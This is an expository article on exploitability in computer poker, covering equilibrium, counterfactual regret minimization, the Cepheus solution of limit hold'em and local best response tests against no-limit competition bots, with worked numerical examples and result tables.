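# Exploitability of Neural Poker Agents With and Without Real-Time Subgame Solving

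## Poker, equilibrium and the definition of exploitability

Computer poker research builds programs, called agents, that play poker against people and each other. Most of the theory concerns heads-up poker, a two-player zero-sum game in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. Every finite game of this kind has an optimal strategy, and the exploitability of any other strategy measures how far it is from that optimum. An agent can use a complete strategy computed beforehand and look up each move. It can also compute during the hand, solving the part of the game that lies ahead. Designs for chess programs have searched ahead in this way since 1950. Schmid (2021) recounts in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that search guided by estimates of how good a position is was long limited to games in which both players see everything.

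### Heads-up hold'em

*Supplementary Materials for DeepStack*, the appendix to the paper on one of the first agents to beat professional players, describes the version of poker usually used in research. Before the deal, the player in the dealer position puts a small blind into the pot, and the other player puts in a big blind, which is twice as large. Each player then receives two private cards, and the first round of betting begins. Three public cards (the flop) are dealt before the second round, a fourth (the turn) before the third, and a fifth (the river) before the last. When acting, a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's wager, or raise it. A call is known as a check when there is nothing to match. If nobody folds, both players show their cards, and the better five-card hand from the seven available wins the pot. The players swap positions for the next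 hand.

In limit hold'em, every bet has a fixed size and each round allows at most four bets. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any whole number of chips from a minimum up to their entire remaining stack. The standard research format gives each player 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds, and resets the stacks after every hand.

Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/g. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 in the big blind and 500 in the small blind, an average of 750 mbb/g, while a professional hopes to win about 50. A strategy with an exploitability above 750 mbb/g therefore has a worse guarantee than folding every hand.

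The two games differ enormously in size. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted their decision points exactly. A decision point, or information set, is everything a player can see when they have to act: their own cards, the public cards and the betting so far. Many decision points are equivalent because suits are interchangeable before any public card appears, which reduces the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards to 169. Johanson gave each count before and after merging equivalent ones, and calculated how much memory a standard solving algorithm would need.

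| | Limit | No-limit, 200 big blinds |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points | 3.194 × 10¹⁴ | 6.375 × 10¹⁶¹ |
| After merging equivalent cards | 1.380 × 10¹³ | 2.755 × 10¹⁶⁰ |
| Memory to solve exactly | 523 terabytes | about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes |

Researchers use both counts, sometimes in the same sentence. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, give 10¹³ for limit and 10¹⁶¹ for no-limit, whereas Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶⁰ for the same games.

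### Equilibrium and why it cannot lose

A strategy, written σ, assigns a probability to every legal action at each of a player's decision points. The probabilities matter because a player who always acted the same way with the same cards would make those cards easier to infer. Suppose a player is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, always bets the strong one and bets the weak one half the time. After a bet, an opponent who knows this strategy can infer that the hand is strong with probability 2/3 and weak with probability 1/3. A player's range is this distribution over the hands they may hold, given the public actions.

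Let u₁(σ₁, σ₂) be the average winnings of player 1 when the players use σ₁ and σ₂. Player 2 then wins u₂ = −u₁. A best response to σ₂ is a strategy for player 1 that reaches

max over σ₁′ of u₁(σ₁′, σ₂).

The best responder knows every probability in the opponent's strategy but does not see the opponent's cards. In a Nash equilibrium, each strategy is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In an ε-equilibrium, neither can gain more than ε by doing so.

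By the minimax theorem, every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value v for which

max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) = v.

Player 1 can thus secure at least v on average against any opponent, and player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of v. In poker, v need not be zero, since the order of betting favours one seat. But if a hand is worth v in the dealer's seat, it is worth −v in the other. An equilibrium player who alternates seats therefore wins at least v on average in one hand and at least −v in the next, for an average total of at least zero. This is why an equilibrium strategy cannot lose in the long run, although it can lose individual hands or sessions.

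Equilibria in these games are also interchangeable. If each player takes their strategy from a different equilibrium, the two strategies still form an equilibrium, so an agent doesn't need to agree with its opponent on which one to play. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a single algorithm for chess, Go and poker, describes equilibrium play as "perfect defence". However, an equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit weak opponents, and a strategy that adapts to such opponents may win far more. The guarantee also disappears with three or more players, and *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that exploitability is traditionally defined only for two-player zero-sum games.

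### Exploitability and NashConv

The exploitability of a strategy is the amount by which its worst-case result falls short of the value of the game. For player 1 it is

e(σ₁) = v − min over σ₂′ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂′),

and for player 2

e(σ₂) = max over σ₁′ of u₁(σ₁′, σ₂) − v.

Either number is zero exactly when the strategy is an equilibrium strategy.

Many papers report a related quantity, NashConv, which is the sum e(σ₁) + e(σ₂) for a pair of strategies. The value v cancels out of the sum and leaves

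NashConv(σ₁, σ₂) = max over σ₁′ of u₁(σ₁′, σ₂) + max over σ₂′ of u₂(σ₁, σ₂′).

NashConv can be computed without v, which is useful because computing v is in general as hard as solving the game. It is the sum of what two best responders win, one against each strategy in the pair. An agent that plays both seats supplies both strategies, and its exploitability per hand is NashConv divided by two. For example, a player who always folds loses one big blind to a best responder in one seat and half a big blind in the other. NashConv is therefore 1.5 big blinds, the figure Timbers and colleagues list, and exploitability is half that, or 750 mbb/g.

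Dividing by two is the usual convention. *OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper on a widely used software library for games research, defines exploitability this way, and *StratFormer* (2026), on an agent that adapts to its opponents, also reports NashConv/2. But *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020), a poker paper, uses "exploitability" for the sum without halving it. Comparing results across papers without checking the definition can therefore introduce an error of a factor of two.

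### Rock-paper-scissors, and the trouble with match results

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to do by hand. Let a win count +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The value is 0, and the only equilibrium strategy chooses each gesture with probability 1/3. Now take a player who chooses rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. An opponent who knows this can expect:

- with paper, 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25
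- with rock, 0.50 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = 0
- with scissors, 0.50 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25

The best response is to play paper every time, and the exploitability is 0.25 per game. Exploitability depends on the whole strategy, not only on the excess of rock. If the same player split his games evenly between rock and paper, playing paper every time would win 0.5 per game from him.

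In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. But the equilibrium player wins, loses and ties equally often against this player, for an average score of 0. A match between them, however long, would suggest that they are equally good. *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* uses nearly the same example to explain why DeepStack's developers did not rely on matches against other programs to judge how close their agent was to equilibrium.

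Timbers and colleagues show the same thing in Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards and, by the count in *StratFormer*, 936 information sets. They trained an agent with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method. It lost 0.72 per game against a near-equilibrium strategy. Its NashConv was 4.78, so a best responder would win 2.39 per game from it. A player choosing actions uniformly at random had a NashConv of 4.74. By this measure the trained agent was no better than random play, although its loss in the match suggested only a moderately weak player.

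Luck also makes small differences in skill hard to detect. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues estimated in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* that a limit player with an advantage of 0.01 small bets per hand would need to play over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

Exploitability measures how an agent fares against the worst possible opponent, regardless of how hard that opponent is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that one clever line of play can beat with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, although the first is a much better player. In poker, a single flaw usually loses a fraction of a blind rather than the whole game, but low exploitability is still better evidence that an agent is strong than high exploitability is that it is weak in practice.

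### Counterfactual regret minimization

The usual way to compute a near-equilibrium strategy for poker is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced. It works by minimizing regret, the difference between what an action would have earned and what the player actually earned.

*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains regret with rock-paper-scissors. A player chooses rock, the opponent chooses paper, and the player loses 1. Paper would have earned 0 and scissors 1, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Regret matching chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret, so the next strategy is 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If the player then chooses scissors against rock, the new regrets are 1, 2 and 0, the totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the next strategy is 1/6, 3/6 and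 2/6.

Poker consists of many decisions in sequence, and CFR runs regret matching separately at each decision point. One iteration goes as follows.

1. Both players start from their current strategies, which on the first iteration give every legal action the same probability.
2. For each decision point the program computes the value of each action, and of the current mixture of actions, on the assumption that both players follow their current strategies from there on.
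3. It multiplies the difference between the two values by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to this point, leaving out the player's own contribution. The result is the counterfactual regret of the action.
4. It adds that regret to a running total and sets the next strategy by regret matching on the totals. If no total is positive, all actions again get equal probability.
5. It adds the current strategy to a running average, weighted by the player's own probability of reaching the point.

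The word "counterfactual" refers to step 3, which computes the value of a hand at a decision point as if the player had deliberately played to get there. The strategy at that point therefore receives useful corrections even when the player would seldom reach it under the current strategy.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decision points. Driving each local regret down is therefore enough. After T iterations the average overall regret is at most

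Δ × |I| × √|A| / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest payoff, |I| the player's number of decision points and |A| the largest number of actions at any of them.

In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret implies low exploitability. If neither player's average regret exceeds ε, then the best fixed strategy against the opponent's average play would have earned each player at most ε more than they actually earned. The two players' actual earnings sum to zero, so their best responses together win at most 2ε. The average strategies therefore have a NashConv of at most 2ε and an exploitability of at most ε. This bound applies to the average strategy, not the last one, which may still be fluctuating. Neller and Lanctot call confusing the two the most common misunderstanding of CFR.

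A bound proportional to 1/√T shrinks slowly, since halving it takes four times as many iterations. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, report that the variant CFR+, which resets negative regret totals to zero and gives later iterations more weight in the average, usually converges much faster in practice than its proven rate. They also show that one very bad action can slow it down early on. With three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000, CFR+ needs 471,407 iterations to settle on the best action, because the first iteration leaves a huge regret on the action worth 0. Weighting each iteration's regrets by the iteration number cuts this to 970.

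### Abstraction, blueprint and translation

Even a fast algorithm needs memory for every decision point. Researchers therefore solved a smaller game, called an abstraction, in place of limit hold'em until computers could handle the full game, and they still do this for no-limit.

Card abstraction groups similar hands into buckets, and the agent plays all the hands in a bucket the same way. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands into ten buckets in each betting round, using a measure of their chance of winning that favours hands with uncertain prospects. This reduced limit hold'em from 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets to 5.73 × 10⁷. Action abstraction keeps only a few bet sizes. Johanson doubts that an agent gains much from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet when the stack is $20,000, so it may as well treat both as $100.

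The solution of the abstract game serves as a strategy for the real one. Brown and Sandholm (2017) call it a blueprint, a term they use for any approximate solution of the whole game. A blueprint has errors because the solver may have stopped before reaching equilibrium in the abstract game, and because the abstract game differs from poker. The first error is easy to measure. After two billion iterations, which took under 14 days on four processors, the ten-bucket strategy of Zinkevich and colleagues was exploitable by only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand within its own abstraction, where opponents are bound by the same buckets. As Zinkevich and colleagues warned, an opponent who can distinguish all the hands may win much more.

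In no-limit poker, opponents can also bet amounts that the abstraction lacks. The traditional remedy is action translation, in which the agent treats such a bet as one of those it knows. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, the abstraction contains a bet of 100 and an all-in bet, and the opponent bets 170. The agent may look up its reply to 100. It then calls too often against a bet of 170, and from then on its stored strategy assumes a smaller pot than the real one. An opponent who learns which bet sizes are missing can choose them deliberately.

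### Play from storage and search at the table

In amortized play, an agent chooses its actions from a stored table or a trained network, with no further solving at the moment of decision. The computation is done in advance and reused across all later hands. Schmid calls the methods behind such agents offline algorithms and distinguishes a table, with an entry for every situation, from implicit storage. A neural network stores its strategy implicitly. It can respond to situations that were absent from its training, but for the purpose of exploitability it is still a fixed strategy. *NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on learning such policies, evaluates them by querying the network at every information set of a small game, recording the probabilities and computing best responses to the resulting strategy.

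Decision-time search solves or improves the strategy for the current situation during play. In poker the natural unit is the subgame, which includes everything that can follow a given public situation, with all the private hands the players may hold there. The solver can make finer distinctions than the blueprint because it handles only a small part of the game. However, it cannot solve the subgame in isolation, because the right play there depends on what the opponent could have earned elsewhere in the game.

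Most strong agents combine precomputation with real-time solving. Libratus, which beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em, had a blueprint strategy for the whole game and solved the rest of the hand in real time from the third betting round on. DeepStack solves again at each decision, but it uses networks trained in advance to estimate values beyond its search horizon, and before the flop it reuses stored results whenever a betting sequence recurs. It is therefore useful to compare agents by how much they search and at which points in the hand. The ideal experiment would keep the blueprint or network fixed and switch the solving on and off.

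Exploitability is harder to measure for agents that search during play than for agents with a stored strategy. Computing a best response requires the agent's action probabilities at every decision point. These can be looked up in a stored strategy, but a searching agent must run its solver at each point to produce them, which is infeasible in a large game. Exact figures for searching agents therefore come mainly from small games. For full no-limit hold'em, researchers rely on lower bounds, such as the winnings of local best response, an exploiter that looks only one action ahead. Within those limits, the question is how exploitable an agent is when it fixes its play in advance, and how much solving during play reduces that exploitability.

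## Limit hold'em, where exploitability can be computed exactly

The Annual Computer Poker Competition began in 2006 with limit hold'em, and most of its entrants tried to approximate an equilibrium. For the first five years, nobody knew how close they came. The ordinary best-response computation visits every state of the game once. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues put limit hold'em at 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, which would take ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson later counted 3.162 × 10¹⁷, which would still take more than three years. The group's 2011 method computed an exact best response in just over a day.

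### A best response in a day

A best-response program works backwards from the end of the hand. For each pair of cards the responder might hold, it adds up the results against every hand the opponent might hold, weighted by the probability that the opponent's strategy reaches that point with that hand. At each of the responder's decisions, it keeps the action with the highest total. The ordinary algorithm repeats much of this work by looking up the opponent's probabilities again for each of the responder's possible hands. These probabilities don't depend on the responder's hand, because the opponent cannot see it.

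Johanson and colleagues avoided this by walking the public tree, whose nodes contain only the bets and the public cards. The program handles all the private hands at a node together.

1. On the way down, it carries a list of the probabilities that the opponent reaches the node with each of up to 1,326 hands.
2. Where the hand ends, it computes a list of values, one for each hand of the responder.
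3. On the way back up, it adds the lists from different branches wherever the opponent or chance acts. Where the responder acts, it picks the best action separately for each hand.

The group estimated that this made the computation about 110 times faster.

The program also saves time at showdowns. Once all five public cards are dealt, each player may hold any of 1,081 pairs, so comparing every hand with every other takes over a million comparisons. The program instead sorts the hands by strength. The value of a hand at showdown is the amount at stake times the difference between the total probability of the weaker opposing hands and that of the stronger ones. Moving to the next hand in the list only shifts the boundaries between these groups, so one pass is enough. Because two players cannot hold the same card, the program subtracts the opposing hands that contain either of the responder's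 cards, then adds back the one hand that contains both, which it has subtracted twice. This evaluation ran 7.7 times faster than the direct comparison.

Treating equivalent suits as one made the public tree 21.5 times smaller, provided that the strategy under test also plays equivalent hands identically. The remaining tree split into 24,570 independent subgames, one for each combination of the seven betting sequences that lead to the flop, the 1,755 distinct flops and the two seats. Each subgame took about four and a half minutes. The total was 76 days of processor time, which 72 processors completed in just over a day.

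### What the matches had hidden

The group computed the exploitability of several programs from the 2010 competition, with permission from their developers. The table compares each program's exploitability with its result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entrant, both in mbb/g.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
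| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper narrowly beat Hyperborean.IRO, although a perfect opponent could win more than twice as much from Rockhopper. PULPO lost only 9 mbb/g to the top program despite an exploitability of almost 400. Instead of aiming for equilibrium, it played without randomizing, which helps against weak opponents, and it won the competition's total-winnings event. All of these programs were far less exploitable than trivial strategies (1,163 mbb/g for always calling and 3,698 for always raising), but even the best could lose more than two and a half times the 50 mbb/g that a professional hopes to win. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent was unlikely to win that much without knowing the whole strategy in advance.

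Polaris, a University of Alberta program, narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007 and narrowly won one in 2008. The 2008 version switched between five stored strategies during a match. Pink, the strategy that approximated an ordinary equilibrium, was exploitable for 235 mbb/g, and the others ranged from 227 to 264. These figures apply to the individual strategies, not to the program that switched between them, because the method requires a fixed strategy.

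Four of the components came from deliberately distorted games. Orange, for example, was the solution to a game in which the winner of a hand received 7% extra. The developers wanted more aggressive play and expected it to make Orange more exploitable. But Orange's exploitability in real poker was 227 mbb/g, slightly lower than Pink's. In a follow-up with a smaller abstraction, a 4% bonus lowered exploitability from 267 to 261 mbb/g. The group suggested that the distortion may hide some of the abstraction's errors, but did not test this.

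### Finer abstractions and overfitting

Developers had assumed that a finer abstraction would give a less exploitable strategy, but earlier experiments with toy poker had found cases where splitting the buckets made the strategy dramatically worse. Johanson and colleagues looked for the same effect in limit hold'em with four ways of grouping hands. In each case, larger abstractions gave lower exploitability, with diminishing returns. This supports the assumption for the abstractions people actually used, but the toy-poker counterexamples show that it does not hold in general.

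As CFR runs, the strategy's exploitability in the abstract game keeps falling. In the full game, it fell quickly at first and then rose slowly, over runs of up to eight billion iterations. The group compared this to overfitting in machine learning. CFR keeps improving the strategy against opponents restricted to the same buckets, but beyond some point these refinements make it worse against opponents without that restriction.

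A later algorithm, CFR-BR, searches within an abstraction for the strategy that is least exploitable in the real game. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports an exploitability of 37 mbb/g for the CFR-BR strategy, against 106 for Hyperborean 2011, which used the same abstraction. So about 65% of Hyperborean's exploitability came from the choice of strategy within the abstraction rather than from the coarseness of the buckets. However, the researchers had to stop using buckets to bring exploitability close to zero.

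### Cepheus

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presented Cepheus, a strategy for the whole of limit hold'em whose only card abstraction was merging equivalent suits. The game has 1.38 × 10¹³ decision points, roughly a thousand times more than any game solved before. Storing the regrets and the strategy would have taken 262 terabytes, even with four-byte numbers.

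The solver was CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero and so returns quickly to an action that did badly early on. Suppose an action has a total regret of −100 and then becomes the best choice, gaining 1 per iteration. Ordinary CFR does not play it for the next hundred iterations, whereas CFR+ plays it after one. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues proved in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015) that CFR+ has the same kind of worst-case bound as CFR. In their tests on random games with 1,000 actions per player, CFR needed 510 iterations to reduce exploitability to 0.001, and CFR+ needed 83.

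CFR+ also suits compression because it updates the entire game in order instead of sampling parts of it. The program multiplied each value by a scaling factor and dropped the fraction. It then sorted the public cards and private hands to put similar situations next to each other, predicted each value from the ones before it, and stored only the errors. This shrank the regrets about thirteenfold, to under 11 terabytes. Rounding too coarsely could have prevented the program from reaching a precise solution. When Tammelin and colleagues tested eleven scaling factors in Rhode Island hold'em, a small test game, runs with four of them failed to reach an exploitability of 1 mbb/g within 2,000 iterations.

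To spread the work over a cluster, the researchers split the part of the game after the second betting round into 110,565 subgames. One machine handled the first two rounds and sent the probabilities of the players' hands to 199 others, which updated their subgames and sent back counterfactual values. After 1,579 iterations, which took 68.5 days and 900 core-years of computation, a best response could win 0.986 mbb/g against the strategy.

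That figure is for the current strategy at the last iteration, although the proofs cover only the average strategy. The researchers had noticed that the current strategy in CFR+ usually converges too, and faster. They also computed an average, found it more exploitable and discarded it. Because they could compute an exact best response, they could check the current strategy directly and did not need a theorem about it.

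The calculation also put the value of the game between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g for the dealer, which confirms players' belief that the dealer has the advantage. During play, Cepheus looks up its actions in the stored solution and does no further solving. It also does not adjust to individual opponents, according to the magazine Card Player.

### What "essentially solved" means

A game is weakly solved when someone has found a strategy that secures at least the value of the game from the opening position. Cepheus falls short of this by up to 0.986 mbb/g, so Bowling and colleagues call limit hold'em "essentially weakly solved", meaning that a lifetime of play would not be enough to tell the strategy from an exact solution with 95% confidence.

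They imagine a person who knows the best response to Cepheus and plays it without error, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That makes 200 × 12 × 365 × 70, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over the lifetime has a standard deviation of 5/√61,320,000, or 0.64 mbb/g. A normally distributed result falls 1.64 standard deviations or more below its mean one time in twenty. The threshold is therefore

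1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds, or about 1 mbb/g.

Against a strategy exploitable for less than this, a perfect opponent has at least a one in twenty chance of being behind after 70 years of play. Against Cepheus, the chance is about 6%. By the same calculation, a perfect opponent of Hyperborean.IRO would have a one in twenty chance of being behind after about 3,700 hands, which is less than two days at that pace.

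The threshold depends on how many hands count as a lifetime of play. A computer could play far more than 61 million, and four times as many hands would halve the threshold. But the remaining error is tiny in practical terms, and a few more weeks of computation would presumably have reduced it further.

Bowling and colleagues compared the older programs again, this time playing each against Cepheus as a fixed opponent for two million hands. All figures are in mbb/g.

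| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Even the most exploitable of these programs lost less than 30 mbb/g to Cepheus, because Cepheus profits from its opponents' mistakes but does not adapt its play to exploit them. Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than its predecessors, although it was much more exploitable. Its developers had solved the abstraction in separate fragments, which allowed finer buckets but did not guarantee that the fragments would fit together well. CFR-BR was about a third as exploitable as Hyperborean 2011 but did no better against Cepheus.

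The group also tested PsOpti4, a program from 2003, which lost 75 mbb/g. It has no exploitability figure because it chose its actions too slowly for a best-response computation to be practical.

Human visitors to the project's website did worse than the programs. The researchers ranked the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands by their results on half of those hands. The top fifth lost 87 mbb/g on the other half.

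### Why the same route is closed in no-limit

Cepheus shows that an agent can play entirely from a stored strategy and be almost unexploitable, if that strategy covers the whole game. No-limit hold'em uses the same cards and has the same four betting rounds, so the obstacle to storing a full strategy for it is the number of ways to bet.

Merging equivalent suits leaves 2.43 × 10⁹ combinations of private and public cards that a player can see on the river. By Johanson's count, 5,670 betting sequences lead to a river decision in limit hold'em. Multiplying the two gives 1.38 × 10¹³ river decision points, nearly all of the decision points in the game. In no-limit with 20,000 chips, the number of betting sequences is 1.13 × 10¹⁵¹ and the product is 2.76 × 10¹⁶⁰.

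A solver stores values for every action at every decision point. Limit hold'em has 3.59 × 10¹³ such entries and no-limit has 8.27 × 10¹⁶⁰, or 2.3 × 10¹⁴⁷ times as many. If no-limit compressed as well as Cepheus did, it would need

10.9 terabytes × 2.3 × 10¹⁴⁷ ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁴⁸ terabytes.

A compression method a thousand times better would still leave 10¹⁴⁵ terabytes. Storing only the first betting round would not help, because that round has 3.5 × 10⁹⁷ decision points, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Using larger chips would not make storage feasible either. The competition's 2009 game had the same 200-blind stacks but only 400 chips per player, and storing it at Cepheus's rate of compression would take 5 × 10³⁴ terabytes.

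Exact exploitability is impractical to compute in full no-limit hold'em because a best-response computation has to follow every betting sequence, even when the strategy being tested is a simple table. Johanson therefore proposed a small no-limit game for testing betting abstractions, with 20 cards, two betting rounds and stacks of ten big blinds. CFR could solve it in 7 gigabytes of memory, and exact best responses would be practical.

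## Precomputed no-limit bots under local best response

Developers of no-limit programs had no equivalent of the 2011 best-response computation, so they judged their bots by tournaments. The top three no-limit bots at the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition were, in order, Carnegie Mellon University's Baby Tartanian8, Eric Jackson's Slumbot and Unfold Poker's Act1. The margin in each match between them was less than 24 mbb/g. All three played from the solution of an abstract game and used action translation for bets outside it. In 2017, Lisý and Bowling's *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* introduced local best response (LBR), an exploiter that needs little computation and won more than 3,000 mbb/g from bots of this kind.

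### How LBR chooses an action

LBR must be able to look up the probability of each of the bot's actions for any public situation and private hand. It plays ordinary hands against the bot and calculates each move when its turn comes, rather than computing a complete counter-strategy in advance.

Throughout the hand, LBR keeps track of the bot's range. At the start, every pair of cards that does not include one of LBR's own is equally likely. When the bot takes action a in public situation s, LBR updates the probability of each hand h by Bayes' rule:

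π(h) ← π(h) × σ(s, h, a),

where σ(s, h, a) is the probability that the bot takes this action with this hand. LBR then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If the bot always raises with one hand and raises with another only one time in ten, a raise makes the second hand ten times less likely relative to the first. The resulting range is exact. The bot may put many hands in one bucket and play them all alike, but LBR still distinguishes them.

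On its turn, LBR compares the value of its options. A fold is worth zero, so chips already in the pot count as belonging to neither player. The calculation has five steps.

1. Deal out every possible combination of the remaining public cards and compute wp, the average probability that LBR's hand wins against the bot's range.
2. Compute the value of calling, where "asked" is the number of chips LBR must add to stay in the hand: U(call) = wp × pot − (1 − wp) × asked.
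3. For each bet of a chips under consideration, look up how often the bot would fold each hand. Weighted by the range, these frequencies add up to fp, the total probability of a fold.
4. Remove the folding hands from the range, rescale what is left, and compute the win probability again. Call the new value wp′. The value of the bet is U(a) = fp × pot + (1 − fp) × [wp′ × (pot + a) − (1 − wp′) × (asked + a)].
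5. Choose the option with the highest value, or fold if none is above zero.

The first term in step 4 covers the case where the bot folds and LBR takes the pot. The second term covers the case where the bot calls, and LBR either wins the pot plus the bot's extra chips or loses its own. The formula treats a raise by the bot as a call and assumes that both players check or call for the rest of the hand. If the bot does raise, LBR updates the range and calculates again.

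### One bet in numbers

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips on the river, each player has 300 left, and the bot checks. For simplicity, assume the bot's hand is strong, medium or weak. LBR's hand beats the medium and weak hands and loses to the strong ones.

| Bot's hand | Range before the check | Probability of checking | Range after the check | Folds to a bet of 100 | Folds to a bet of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
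| Strong | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | never | never |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | always | always |

Multiplying the range before the check by the probability of checking gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives the range after the check. LBR has the better hand with probability 0.8, and a check costs nothing, so

U(check) = 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 0 = 80.

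Against a bet of 100, the bot folds with probability 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.2 = 0.5. The hands that stay in are strong with probability 0.4 and medium with probability 0.6, so wp′ is 0.6 and

U(100) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100) = 90.

Against an all-in bet of 300, the bot folds with probability 0.7. Two thirds of the hands that stay in are strong, so

U(300) = 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (1/3 × 400 − 2/3 × 300) = 50.

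LBR therefore bets 100. The larger bet is worse because it makes the opponent fold most of the medium hands, which LBR beats, and continue mainly with strong ones.

### Why the winnings are a lower bound

LBR follows a legal poker strategy based on its own cards, the public cards, the betting and the bot's strategy. A best responder has the same information, so LBR's average winnings cannot exceed those of a best response. The assumption about checks and calls may be badly wrong, and so may the utilities calculated from it, but the reported figure is the number of chips LBR actually wins. The players alternate seats, so the winnings are directly comparable with exploitability.

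By the same argument, any variant of LBR gives a valid lower bound on exploitability, whether it allows other bets, looks further ahead or forbids betting in some rounds. The highest bound is the most informative. The bounds are statistical estimates because LBR plays a finite number of hands.

Some bots choose randomly between two translations of an unfamiliar bet, so their exact probabilities are hard to obtain. LBR can estimate them by averaging many samples. The bot must then draw a fresh sample for its actual move, because reusing one would give LBR information about that move that a best responder would not have.

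LBR's running time depends on how the bot works. To evaluate a bet, LBR needs the bot's reply with each of the 1,326 possible hands. With n bets to consider, playing a hand can take about 1,326 × n times as long as in a normal match. But a bot that solves the rest of the game during play computes its reply for all hands at once, so the factor is only about n + 1. LBR is therefore also practical against searching agents such as DeepStack, which it later failed to beat.

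### The competition bots

Lisý and Bowling tested four bots: Slumbot 2016, Act1 2016, and two that the University of Alberta had entered in earlier competitions, Hyperborean 2013 and 2014. They also asked to test Baby Tartanian8, but its developers could not support the test before the deadline. Lisý and Bowling expected that bot to be highly exploitable because its developers had used purification, which replaces a randomized choice with its most probable action, to fit it within the competition's disk limit.

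For each setting, LBR played 2 × 50,000 duplicate hands. In duplicate play, both sides play the same cards from both seats, which removes some of the luck. LBR could choose from one of four sets of actions:

- fold and call only
- fold, call, a bet the size of the pot, and all-in, known as FCPA
- the bets in the bot's own abstraction
- fold, call, all-in and 55 fractions of the pot, from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot ("56 bets").

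In some settings, LBR used its calculation in all four betting rounds. In others, it only checked or called until the turn, the third round. The table gives its winnings in mbb/g.

| LBR's actions | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | 1–4 | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| Fold, call | 3–4 | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | 390 ± 55 |
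| FCPA | 3–4 | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
| Bot's own bets | 3–4 | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | not tested | not tested |
| 56 bets | 1–4 | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
| 56 bets | 3–4 | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

Act1 did best but still lost 3,302 mbb/g in its worst setting. Subtracting the margin of error gives 3,180 mbb/g, so Lisý and Bowling concluded with 97.5% confidence that each bot was exploitable for more than that, which is over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Hyperborean 2013 lost more than 750 mbb/g even when LBR could never bet and only called or folded based on the pot odds.

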